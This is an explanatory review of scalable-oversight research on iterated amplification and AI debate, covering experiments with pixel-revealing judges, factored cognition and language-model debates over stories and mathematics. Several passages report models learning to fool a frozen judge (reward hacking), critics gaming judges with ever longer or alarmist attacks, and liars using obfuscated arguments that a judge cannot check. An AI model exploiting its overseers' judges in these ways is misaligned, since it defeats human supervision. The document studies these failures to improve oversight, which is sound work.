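Errors that follow a pattern survive because X can learn them. Suppose a bug makes H leave out the extra step for odd exponents. Cubes become squares, because 3 splits into 1 + 1 with nothing added. A sixth power, built from two cubes, becomes a fourth power, and a thirteenth power becomes an eighth. X would easily learn this faulty rule because it is regular. It replaces each exponent with the largest power of two that doesn't exceed it. Of the 62 exponents from 2 to 63, only 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 would reliably give the right result.

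X would still agree almost perfectly with its training data. The curriculum would move on to larger permutations, and further training would make X more confident in the wrong rule. In a puzzle, the researchers would catch the bug as soon as they scored X against the correct answers. Where no such answers exist, the decomposition can define the task, as Christiano and colleagues point out, so a consistent mistake in it becomes part of the definition.

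### A follow-up with a supervisor that fails

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, used the original program to try to measure how such failures spread. Christiano and Shlegeris had released the code with a warning not to expect it to run, and they did not intend it for reproducing the results. Möhn and William Saunders, a researcher at the nonprofit Ought, had to adapt it before it worked.

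Möhn's *Announcing the Farlamp project* proposed switching X from imitation to reinforcement learning, making the supervisor fail on purpose, and seeing how the failure rate of the whole system changed. Möhn wanted to know whether amplification always needs a separate step to restore reliability. One such step would be to ask three copies and take the majority answer. If each copy fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about 0.03% of the time, but voting doesn't correct a failure that all three share.

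Möhn began with the supervised version, using a very small model, easy tasks and short training runs. The model learned to be more reliable than its overseer, which here means H′ working with copies of the model. The 2018 curves showed the opposite, with X always a little less accurate than the amplified system at the same depth. The two results are compatible because X's teacher in 2018 was still improving, while Möhn's teacher also made injected mistakes, which X could average away if they had no pattern.

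Möhn called the result encouraging but warned that experiments this small don't yield many insights. His other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his own mistakes.

The project ended soon afterward. Möhn explains in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) that Paul Christiano had funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, that his results were not obviously good enough to compel more funding, and that two grantmaking funds then turned him down. He left the field in March 2020 without reporting results from the reinforcement-learning version. That version would have been the more informative test, because training a model to maximize reward pushes it toward finding the supervisor's failures.

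### What small models can learn from easier problems

Lee and colleagues provided much better evidence about patterned errors in 2025, when they trained small Transformers on the models' own answers to slightly harder problems. When this failed, mistakes in one round's answers made the next round's answers worse until accuracy collapsed, in an "error avalanche". Most wrong digits in addition were off by one, and dropped digits clustered near the end of the number.

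Lee and colleagues then planted mistakes. In some runs they replaced answers with random numbers of the same length. In others they imitated the model's own typical errors by changing the last three digits by one or deleting some of them. They did this after the fifth or the twentieth round and tracked the next five rounds. The imitated errors did more damage than the random ones, as the smoothing argument predicts. Models could also tolerate more bad data after twenty rounds than after five.

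The models never unlearned their mistakes. When a model got additions wrong and then trained on its wrong answers, its accuracy on those additions fell further with every round. It could still progress to adding longer numbers, apparently by treating the bad examples as exceptions. This is reassuring about scattered errors, but it also means that more training won't correct them.

Filtering helped a great deal. For five-digit by six-digit multiplication, models trained from different random starting points were right 31% of the time on average. When Lee and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least four of five models agreed, 93.3% of those were correct. For paths through a maze, checking that every move was legal worked much better than checking only that the path ended in the right place. H's one-line filter for shortest path is a similar check, so it may account for some of the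 stability in 2018.

These models needed no decomposition for addition, but they did for multiplication. Lee and colleagues report that training on bare multiplication questions and answers generalizes too poorly to harder problems for the method to work, so they had to write each solution as a series of partial products. With that format and filtering, models that started with five-digit numbers reached near-perfect accuracy on nine-digit ones by the thirty-first round. People had still decided how to break up the problem, but they put that decision into the training data instead of into a supervisor.

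The permutation task of Wang and colleagues helps explain why X could learn deep questions at all, which was the other half of the 2018 success. In one experiment, a standard Transformer had to apply four permutations given in its input, alternating with four it had to memorize. It learned this from 100,000 examples that mixed chains of length one, two and four. A second Transformer trained only on chains of length four failed to learn the task.

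They explain that partial solutions to a long chain have no correlation with the final answer. A network halfway to the right method therefore scores no better than one that is guessing, and gradient descent gets no signal to improve it. Shorter chains provide the missing intermediate steps. In their proof for a curriculum, the layers learn the successive doublings one at a time, and errors inside the network grow only in proportion to the number of layers rather than doubling at each stage. A chain of 16 therefore accumulates five layers' worth of error.

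X's training questions in 2018 also ranged from easy to hard, with a fifth of the permutation questions coming from each level of depth. Wang and colleagues used correct labels throughout, so their proof can't explain why the labels X helped produce were good enough. H's exact rules and lookups are a better explanation. The experimenters supplied both those rules and the range of difficulty. On a real task, someone would have to arrange the questions from easy to hard, and Lee and colleagues note that there is no settled way to measure difficulty in fields such as mathematics or natural language.

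The staircase may affect how a model solves a problem as well as whether it succeeds. *The Role of Task Complexity in Emergent Abilities of Small Language Models* (2025) reports strong evidence that the order of training changes which algorithm small models learn for basic mathematical operations. So a version of X trained by amplification and one trained on correct answers might have learned different methods, even if their test scores are the same. Christiano and colleagues compared only their accuracy.

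### Putting people back in

Experiments with people are needed to test whether they can produce the decompositions that the programs supplied. Ought ran many of these under the name "factored cognition", which means solving a hard problem through many small contributions from people who each see only a little of it. In its early experiments, people broke down whole tasks. In 2019 it switched to the easier job of breaking down the evaluation of work an expert had already done.

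Ought (2020) describes one of these experiments, which used 49 film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims, each with supporting quotations, and another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

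Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. Of the 11 claims it accepted, 10 were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Requiring every step to pass naturally leads to many rejections. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, the method accepts a sound four-step argument only about 66% of the time.

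Even the 69% figure is generous, because Ought chose the cutoffs for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Other reasonable cutoffs gave 59% or 55%. Judges' estimates for the same step also varied widely, and it was not possible to tell from the data whether two layers were better than one.

The errors are more informative than the score. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues were scattered through the review, such as a mention that one of them had finished college, but no short quotation could show this. Judges also failed to notice when a subclaim left out something the main claim needed. In these cases each piece looked fine, but together the pieces didn't establish the claim. That can't happen in permutation powering,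 where H's rule for combining answers is exact.

Some human tasks split more cleanly. *Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment in which people took short turns at a shared problem, to get a sense of how hard it is to solve problems through this kind of crowdsourcing. One participant recalled a question about prime numbers that needed a fast primality test. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, because anyone could state exactly what it had to do.

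Ought's judges only assessed trees that experts had built after reading the entire review, but the supervisor in amplification has to choose subquestions without being able to do the whole task. In 2019, Ought also tried having language models split questions into subquestions, and reached 30% accuracy on a set of complicated questions that had to be answered from the web. That result is weak evidence about later models, which are far more capable.

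OpenAI took a larger step in 2021 with summaries of entire novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a book, then to summarize those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could do this quickly without having read the book, because they worked from the model's summaries of its parts. Christiano was one of the researchers. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the project as a test of ways to supervise AI on work that people find hard to evaluate.

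The model produced sensible summaries of whole books, and about 5% of the books got summaries that matched the quality of those written by people. This is evidence that people can supervise a task in pieces, even when the text is messy and there is no exact answer. It is weaker evidence that people can work out how to divide a task, because the researchers split every book the same way, by position in the text. In fiction, this split can lose important details. Something in chapter two may matter only because of what happens in chapter thirty, and whoever summarizes chapter two has no reason to keep it.

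The finished model also still builds its summary of each book from summaries of the sections, whereas X had to learn to answer without the tree. The book project therefore brought people and real text back into amplification but left out the step in which a model learns to do the whole job at once.

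## Did the contest between debaters cause the gain?

In the 2018 digit game, the honest player won 88.9% of debates with six pixels, while the judge alone recognized 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. In the debates, players who could see the digit chose the pixels, and they were competing against each other. If the gain came entirely from well-chosen pixels, a single player could have produced it without a contest.

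Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, so their results can't separate these explanations. The comparison also doesn't match their theory, which says that a judge can settle more questions with two competing agents than with one, whereas choosing pixels at random involves no agent.

The missing comparison is consultancy, in which one agent names an answer and picks all the evidence, unopposed. The 2018 team had no such baseline to copy. Julian Michael, a researcher at New York University, says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that his team introduced it in a 2023 study of human debaters.

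Experimenters often assign the consultant an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. In the "open consultancy" of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The 2026 rerun of the digit game uses this form, so its consultant can defend the true answer if that scores best.

### The game in the rerun

The rerun uses three collections of images, each with ten classes: MNIST digits, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles). The experimenters also made a whitened version of each collection. Whitening gives all ten classes the same average image and the same simple correlations between pixels, which leaves only more complicated patterns to tell the classes apart. A program that just adds up weighted pixel values can then do no better than guess.

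The program divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them, so there are 58,905 possible views. As in 2018, the judge is a small network trained on random views and then frozen.

The agent names a class. In consultancy, it then reveals all four cells. In the two-turn debate, it reveals two cells and an opponent reveals the other two. In the four-turn debate, they take turns revealing one cell at a time. The opponent tries to make the judge's score for the agent's class as low as possible.

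Write $p_c(m)$ for the probability the judge gives class $c$ when it sees view $m$. The agent names the class with the highest value of

$$\max_m\, p_c(m)\ \text{ in consultancy},\qquad \max_a \min_b\, p_c(a\cup b)\ \text{ in two-turn debate},$$

where $a$ is the agent's pair of cells and $b$ is the opponent's. Against the frozen judge, the program computes these values exactly by trying every possibility.

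Nobody tells the agent whether to be honest, so the rerun can measure selection accuracy, which is how often an agent with a free choice names the right class. The 2018 experiment gave only a rough minimum for this rate. The rerun also measures judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's own top choice is right given what it has seen. Selection accuracy matters more for debate's purpose because it measures the answers users would get.

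### Results with a frozen judge

On MNIST, the judge recognized 60.6% of digits from one random view. A perfectly played consultancy, which has a single agent and no opponent, gave the right digit 90.4% of the time, and a perfectly played debate about 95.3%. So a single agent could have produced about 30 of the roughly 35 percentage points that debate gained over random views.

The experimenters also averaged the judge's scores over all 58,905 views of an image and took the class with the highest average. That class was correct 93.5% of the time, a better result than consultancy, even though nobody had selected any evidence.

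The average is a generous baseline because it draws on every cell in the image, while the judge in a real game sees four. But the agent sees the whole image and can calculate the average. If the judge always saw a random view and rewarded the agent according to the score it gave the agent's answer, the agent's best policy would be to name the class with the highest average. Irving and colleagues did not report this baseline. If their judge behaved similarly, random pixels alone might have brought an agent close to the headline 88.9%.

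The table gives the percentage of right answers for all six image sets. The consultancy and debate columns show selection accuracy at full strength, and the debate column uses the four-turn version.

| Images | Judge, one random view | Average over all views | Consultancy | Debate | Network that sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
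| Clothing | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| Photographs | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 69.6 |

Across both versions of debate, the lead over consultancy ranges from 4.8 to 22.9 points. The lead is smallest on plain MNIST, the dataset Irving and colleagues happened to use, where an opponent makes little difference. On the whitened clothing images, the consultant named the right class less often than the judge did from a single random view.

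The consultant does badly there because it looks for the most extreme score among 58,905 views. Suppose one view in a thousand makes the judge almost certain of some wrong class. Such views would rarely be drawn at random and would hardly affect the average. But each image would have about 59 of them, and the consultant would pick a wrong class if even one scored higher than the best view for the true class.

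An opponent makes such flukes hard to exploit. In the two-turn debate, the agent controls only two of the four cells, and the opponent can add any of 561 pairs. A misleading pair helps the agent only if the judge stays fooled whichever pair the opponent adds.

Debate beat the average on three of the six sets and fell short of it on the other three. Its largest lead was 1.8 points, on MNIST. The opponent therefore restored the accuracy lost to unopposed selection, but added little beyond the judge's average opinion. A much larger gain was possible. When a program showed the judge the four cells that were most convincing for the class picked by the network that saw the whole image, the judge reached 99.2% on MNIST and 96.8% on the whitened clothing.

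Adding an opponent slightly reduced the judge's accuracy on MNIST. The judge was right 88.8% of the time after two-turn debates and 89.9% after four-turn debates, compared with 90.4% under consultancy. Half the cells in a debate come from an opponent trying to weaken the agent's case, so the judge has worse evidence when the agent is right. The experimenters chose not to give debate extra cells to compensate, reasoning that a good method of supervision should do better with the same information.

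### Weaker and stronger agents

The rerun also varies the strength of the agents by making them quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks its options from best to worst and picks at random from the top portion of the list. The smaller that portion, the stronger the agent. The weakest agent picks at random from the whole list, and the strongest always takes the best option.

A quantilizer limits the harm from flukes by picking at random from its best options. If it draws from the top tenth of all views, it shows any given view at most ten times as often as it would by picking at random from all of them. So if one view in a thousand is badly misleading, it shows a misleading one at most 1% of the time. An agent that always takes the best option could show a misleading view every time. In the rerun, only the choice of cells is random, and the agent still names the class it expects to score best.

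On all six image sets, the consultant named the right class less often as it grew stronger. From the weakest setting to the strongest, its selection accuracy fell by 3.1 points on MNIST and 22.8 points on whitened MNIST. The weakest consultant shows random views, so its best answer is the class with the highest average score. No stronger consultant did noticeably better.

Debate stayed much closer to that starting level, ranging from 4.0 points below it to 1.8 above at full strength. This is an advantage if nobody can control how strong the agents become. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a related pattern in reading comprehension. Judges became more accurate as models were trained to win debates, but not as consultants were trained to persuade.

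The advantage nearly disappears when each method uses agents of the strength that suits it best. Debate then leads consultancy in selection accuracy by 0.4 to 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. Consultancy leads in judge accuracy on four sets. But finding the best strength requires right answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

A moderately strong consultant helps the judge. On the whitened clothing set, the judge was right 55.6% of the time with one random view, 63.2% with a consultant at the most helpful strength, and 50.6% with a consultant at full strength. Judge accuracy rose and then fell as the consultant got stronger on every set except plain MNIST, where it kept rising up to full strength.

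The experimenters also matched strong agents against weak opponents, and weak agents against strong ones. A stronger opponent generally made the agent name the right class slightly more often, but it made the judge's own verdict less accurate. So the contest can improve the agent's answers while making the evidence harder for the judge to interpret.

### Judges that learn from the debates

The frozen judge learned from random views, and it treats cells chosen to persuade it as if they were random too. Debate theory doesn't account for this weakness, because it assumes a judge limited only by computing power. Debate might look good only because it compensates for the weakness.

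To find out, the experimenters trained new judges on the cells that agents choose. At each step, the agents look for their best moves against the current judge, and the judge then learns from the correct label for the view they produce. Irving and colleagues avoided this method because it requires the correct answers. The experimenters agree that it isn't a realistic way to supervise anything, but they use it to find out why debate works.

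The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a similar experiment with text, in which a judge learned alongside debaters who argued over a passage it couldn't read. In 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that never saw the arguments stayed at about 67%. Training the judge clearly helped, but the no-argument baseline, like the random-pixel baseline, can't show whether the opponent mattered.

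A full search at every training step would have been too slow, so the rerun's agents considered only a sample of moves. Each method could run the judge on 1,296 possible outcomes per image. The consultant compared 1,296 complete views, while the agent in the two-turn debate compared 36 pairs of cells, with 36 possible replies to each.

In the main version, the judge also saw which class the agent had named. The table gives selection accuracy for two image sets, with debate in its two-turn form. In the "Roles hidden" control, the judge saw the four cells in shuffled order and couldn't tell who had revealed which.

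| Method | MNIST | MNIST, roles hidden | Clothing, whitened | Clothing, whitened, roles hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4 | | 75.5 | |
| Debate, opponent only attacks | 93.4 | 94.1 | 75.4 | 75.9 |
| Debate, opponent names a class before the reveal | 94.0 | 93.3 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Debate, opponent names a class after the reveal | 94.1 | 93.8 | 75.5 | 75.3 |

No form of debate clearly beat consultancy. Debate's best result was a lead of 0.8 points on the clothing images. With 10,000 test images, chance alone can easily produce a gap that size, and the experimenters trained only one judge for each entry. In a separate run on the photographs, two-turn debate led by about one point, which they also judged to be within the noise.

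Training the judge helped consultancy about as much as adding an opponent did. On the whitened clothing, consultancy with a frozen judge reached 50.6%. Training the judge raised this to 75.5%, while adding an opponent and keeping the judge frozen raised it to 73.6%. The comparison is inexact because the search was sampled, but the two changes seem to fix much the same problem.

The trained judges mostly learned to believe the agent, and their verdicts matched its answer almost perfectly. The agent was usually right because the judges had also learned to mark down claims that the visible cells contradicted. Hiding who had revealed each cell made little difference, so the judges weren't relying much on the fact that two rivals had chosen the evidence.

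Knowing who had revealed each cell seemed to matter more when the judge couldn't see the agent's answer. After two-turn debates on MNIST with an opponent that only attacked, the judge was right 92.3% of the time if it knew who had revealed each cell and 87.0% if it didn't. In four-turn debates the figures were 85.2% and 73.7%. But a judge that doesn't know the agent's answer can use the roles to tell which cells the agent picked to support that answer. The gap may therefore reflect the missing answer rather than the judge's skill at following a contest. With consultancy, the judge was right 95.8% of the time in this version, still more often than in any of the debates.

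These results count against the idea that the contest adds something a well-prepared judge can't get from a single agent. They are weaker evidence than the exact results with the frozen judge. Although both methods call the judge the same number of times, the consultant picks the best of 1,296 views while a debater picks the best of only 36 pairs. The opponent also tests only 36 of its 561 possible replies, so it is more likely to miss one that would counter a misleading pair.

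The amount of search mattered as much as the choice of method. In a later run on the whitened clothing with a slightly larger judge, consultancy scored 73.6% with 324 views to compare and 76.6% with 1,296. Four-turn debates scored well below two-turn debates in nearly every test with trained judges, and the experimenters found no clear explanation. Limited sampling is a plausible cause, because a four-turn debater compares only six cells per move, and the two versions scored almost the same when the search was exact.

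### When the opponent agrees

The full debate proposal lets both agents give the same answer, and the rerun shows what can go wrong when they do.

When the opponent must name a class before the cells appear, its best reply to a strong answer is often to name the same class. Neither side can then gain anything, so neither has a reason to prefer that the judge see some cells rather than others. On MNIST, in the version where the judge couldn't see the answers, judge accuracy fell to 58.4%, about the same as with random cells. The agent still named the right digit 93.8% of the time, so the possibility of a challenge was enough to keep its answers accurate even when no real contest followed.

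The experimenters address this by letting the opponent name its class only after all four cells are visible. The opponent therefore has to look for cells that make some rival class win, which keeps the evidence informative. In the same version of the game, this change raised judge accuracy to 87.8%, although selection accuracy dropped to 88.1%.

In another variation, the experimenters trained some judges to report only whether the agent's answer was right, instead of scoring all ten classes. For ten of the 13 judges, the agent's accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, even though the judges' training error kept shrinking. These judges may have learned to always answer "wrong", which is correct nine times out of ten when the agent guesses but gives the agent no signal to improve.

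### Is protecting the judge enough?

The experimenters conclude that the opponent mainly kept the agent from exploiting the frozen judge's mistakes. If debate had the extra power here that it has in theory, some pair of cells would convince the judge no matter what the opponent added, and debate would therefore be more accurate than consultancy even with a judge trained for the job. They found no sign of this, though they don't rule it out for larger judges or more complex images.

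The networks were small, and each cell was a coarse block. Four cells covered a ninth of the image, whereas the six pixels in the 2018 experiment covered less than 1%. The debaters also couldn't argue. In an extra test, they could attach a one-bit symbol to each cell, but accuracy hardly changed, and the agent used its symbols mostly to repeat the class it had already named.

A supporter of debate can accept all of this and reply that debate is meant to protect the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, researchers at Google DeepMind, take roughly this view. They call avoiding misalignment caused by mistakes in supervision "the primary motivation for debate". They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

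In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of protection with language models. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, which may partly explain why the model was slower to exploit the judge, but the pattern matches the result with the frozen judge in the pixel game.

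Human judges also resemble the frozen judge more than the trained one. Nobody can correct their verdicts on questions whose answers are unknown, so agents that optimize hard enough could keep exploiting the same biases. An opponent that prevents this is valuable even if it does nothing else.

This defense still gives up part of the original case. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would extend what a judge can settle. They wrote that "debate is not designed as a solution to robustness issues" and expected to need other methods for those. A supervisor who only wants protection has other options, such as updating the judge or limiting how hard the agent optimizes. In the pixel game, showing random cells worked about as well as debate. That won't work everywhere, since a few random lines from a book will rarely answer a particular question about it. Kenton and colleagues prefer debate for a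 different reason. They hope it will keep working as models improve, because the model being trained also supplies the criticism.

An opponent can exploit the judge too. In early runs of the mathematics experiment, critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, and even then the critics used capital letters and claimed that solutions had catastrophic flaws. The pixel game restricts the opponent more tightly, because all it can do is reveal two parts of the real image.

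## Does a judge who sees less stand in for a judge who understands less?

In the digit game, the judge had less information than the debaters. This stood in for the case Irving and colleagues cared about, where the judge reasons less well than the debaters. A revealed pixel is always accurate and the judge can read it directly, but a step in an expert's argument may be false, and the judge may be unable to tell even when examining it.

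### A question that four bits can't answer

Suppose two debaters can see 64 bits hidden from the judge, each set by a coin flip, and the judge has to decide whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the judge may look at only four bits, it makes no difference which four the debaters reveal. The other 60 are as likely to contain an odd number of ones as an even number, so the judge can only guess. The same would be true if the judge saw 63 of the bits.

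Suppose the debaters can also make claims. The number of ones is even, but Alice says it is odd. She must then say whether each half of the bits contains an odd or an even number of ones, and her answers must be consistent with her first claim. If she calls the left half odd, for example, she has to call the right half even. Because her first claim is wrong, exactly one of these answers is wrong. Bob counts the ones in each half and points to the wrong answer.

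Alice now has to split that half in the same way, and Bob points again. Over six rounds, the disputed group shrinks from 64 bits to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. The judge looks at that bit, and Alice loses. If she had told the truth at the start, every claim she needed to make would have been true, and the last bit would have confirmed it.

The judge has now seen one bit instead of four and can answer the question. The bit is decisive only because Alice's earlier claims committed her to a value for it. The prime-counting argument in the 2018 paper works the same way.

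Debaters in the digit game could make no claims between the opening labels and the verdict. A debater couldn't, for example, say that the loop at the top of the digit was closed and then have to defend that claim. The game therefore left out the step the theory relies on. The cat and dog game included that step, but it produced no proper count of wins.

### What revealing features can and can't do

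Kovařík and Carey analyzed debates without such claims in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. Their model, "feature debate", builds on the digit game. The world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the right answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed $N$. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that a debater chose it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

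If the answer depends on no more than $N$ features, the truth wins, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without the opponent's help. With one more relevant feature, this is no longer guaranteed. If the question is whether the sum of $N+1$ bits is odd or even, either debater can keep the judge's estimate at one half by withholding bits. The best answer for both debaters is then "one half", which is always wrong.

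Other questions favor one side. Suppose the honest answer is that all $K$ parts of a machine work. The honest debater has to show every part, while the liar only has to avoid showing any. The liar can also reveal a fact that seems to refute the honest answer, and the honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the fact that explains it away. Enough of these distractions will use up the honest debater's turns.

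Feature debate does much better when each feature is a separate clue. The judge's belief, measured as the logarithm of the odds, is then a simple sum:

$$\text{final belief}=\text{initial belief}+e_1+e_2+\dots+e_{2N},$$

where $e_i$ is the strength of the $i$th clue, positive for one answer and negative for the other. Each debater plays the strongest clues available, and the order of play doesn't matter. Handwritten digits are probably closer to this case than to the odd-or-even question, since ink in the top right corner counts against a 6 almost regardless of what else is visible. That may be why six pixels went so far.

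The model also implies that if reversing the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth well. The 2018 digit game without precommitment did poorly by that standard, although imperfect search may be part of the reason.

Kovařík and Carey did not analyze debates with broader claims, but they wrote that such claims and the commitments they create "seem critical for the success of debate."

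### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Language models made it possible to run larger tests of debates in which the debaters make claims. Several teams used QuALITY, a collection of difficult questions about long texts, and mostly chose its science-fiction stories. The debaters read the story and defend different answers. The judge reads only their arguments and short quotations, which software checks against the text. These studies still test a judge who has less information than the debaters, but the debaters can now argue about what the evidence means.

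Arnesen and colleagues list several earlier studies in which debates between people failed to help the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer and more flexible debates. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters and use up to 250 of them for quotations, which is about 1% of an average story. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. The judge saw neither side's statement until both were ready, because liars often take longer to write.

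Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Many of the errors looked avoidable, since in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy.

Stronger models changed that. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue for three rounds and limited every transcript to 900 words, so that debate wouldn't have the advantage of giving the judge more to read. The strongest debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive. The table gives the percentage of questions judges answered correctly.

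| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Models were also more convincing when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. These findings support the 2018 expectation that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without trustworthy quotations, a liar could invent a different story. They also say their debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text.

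Arnesen and colleagues trained a small language model to win debates against itself. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. On 433 questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version that had only imitated earlier debates.

The researchers also separated the possible reasons for debate's advantage. The judge was right 68% of the time when it heard one consultant. When it judged a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged its scores, accuracy rose to 72%. When it read both consultants' cases together, it reached 75%. Debate, in which each side could also answer the other, reached 77%. So seven points of the nine-point gain came from hearing both cases, without any refutation. Debates with a single round, where neither side could reply, worked as well as debates with two.

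Debate did work in this experiment, but mainly because it gave the judge better evidence. This weakens the 2018 explanation that debate works because each side exposes the other's errors. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones, while trained consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated their quotations. The judge benefited in much the same way in the digit game, where the debaters helped mainly by finding informative pixels.

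### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the example with 64 bits, Bob can always count the ones in the disputed half. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when honest debaters couldn't do this. People debated physics problems before judges who could reason well but didn't know much physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This is a real reasoning gap, because the judge can read the whole problem and still not know the answer.

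At first, liars won by dodging questions or by changing what their words meant as the debate went on. The team countered the changing meanings with cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy didn't know which point would come up later, so a liar had to settle on one meaning or risk an open contradiction. With human players, a teammate who had read only the early part of the debate stood in for the copy.

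The problem they couldn't fix is the obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can locate. Suppose the liar wants to defend a false answer $F$. The liar picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can check and that seems about as likely to be true as false, and then claims

$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A\Rightarrow F.$$

Together these imply $F$. If $A$ is false, the first claim is wrong. If $A$ is true, the second is wrong, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. The honest debater knows that exactly one of them is wrong but not which. The liar can split each claim in the same way, which gives four claims with one error among them, then eight, and 64 after six rounds. An honest debater who has to guess at every split would reach the false one in one debate out of 64.

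An honest argument can look just like an obfuscated one. One honest answer to a physics problem ran to about 30 steps before the team had written out half of it. A dishonest debater can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would say about an obfuscated one. The judge can rarely tell the two apart by checking a few steps, because almost all the steps in the dishonest argument are correct too. If one step in 1,000 is bad, checking ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

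Obfuscated arguments undermine the reasoning behind the single pixel in the cat and dog game, where an unchallenged claim counts as conceded. That rule is reasonable for claims about a pixel's color, because both players can see the pixel. But when an argument is obfuscated, the opponent's failure to find an error is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Debate's theoretical promise is also more limited, because the PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano write that if the debaters can do only a moderate amount of computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may also use random choices.

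An honest expert can't always avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument, because experts often rely on concepts and intuitions that a layperson lacks. Without these, the argument may become enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes this point about AI systems. A chain of reasoning that is short for an AI judge may be too long for the AI even to produce in a form that people can check. The debaters can then explore only part of it, and this is when obfuscated arguments cause trouble.

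Amplification has a similar weakness. Rohin Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, explains that it will reach a wrong answer if the question happens to be split in an obfuscated way. Barnes describes such a split as one that includes questions the model can't answer. The five 2018 puzzles could not show this weakness, because the researchers had chosen subquestions that X could learn to answer.

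Shah wasn't sure how serious the problem would be in practice. The physics debates showed that people can construct such arguments, but nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

### Debates about problems the judge can see

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of gap directly, using nine tasks with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The last task added images, which the judge could also see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

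When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than without help. None did as well as when it read the article itself. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Effect of debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Worse |

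Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. The weakest judge probably couldn't follow the debates, and the strongest had no gap to close. Success with hidden information was therefore a poor guide to how much debate helped a judge who lacked skill, so the 2018 substitution made a difference. Debaters arguing for the truth often had an advantage, but it grew with their skill only when the article was hidden from the judge.

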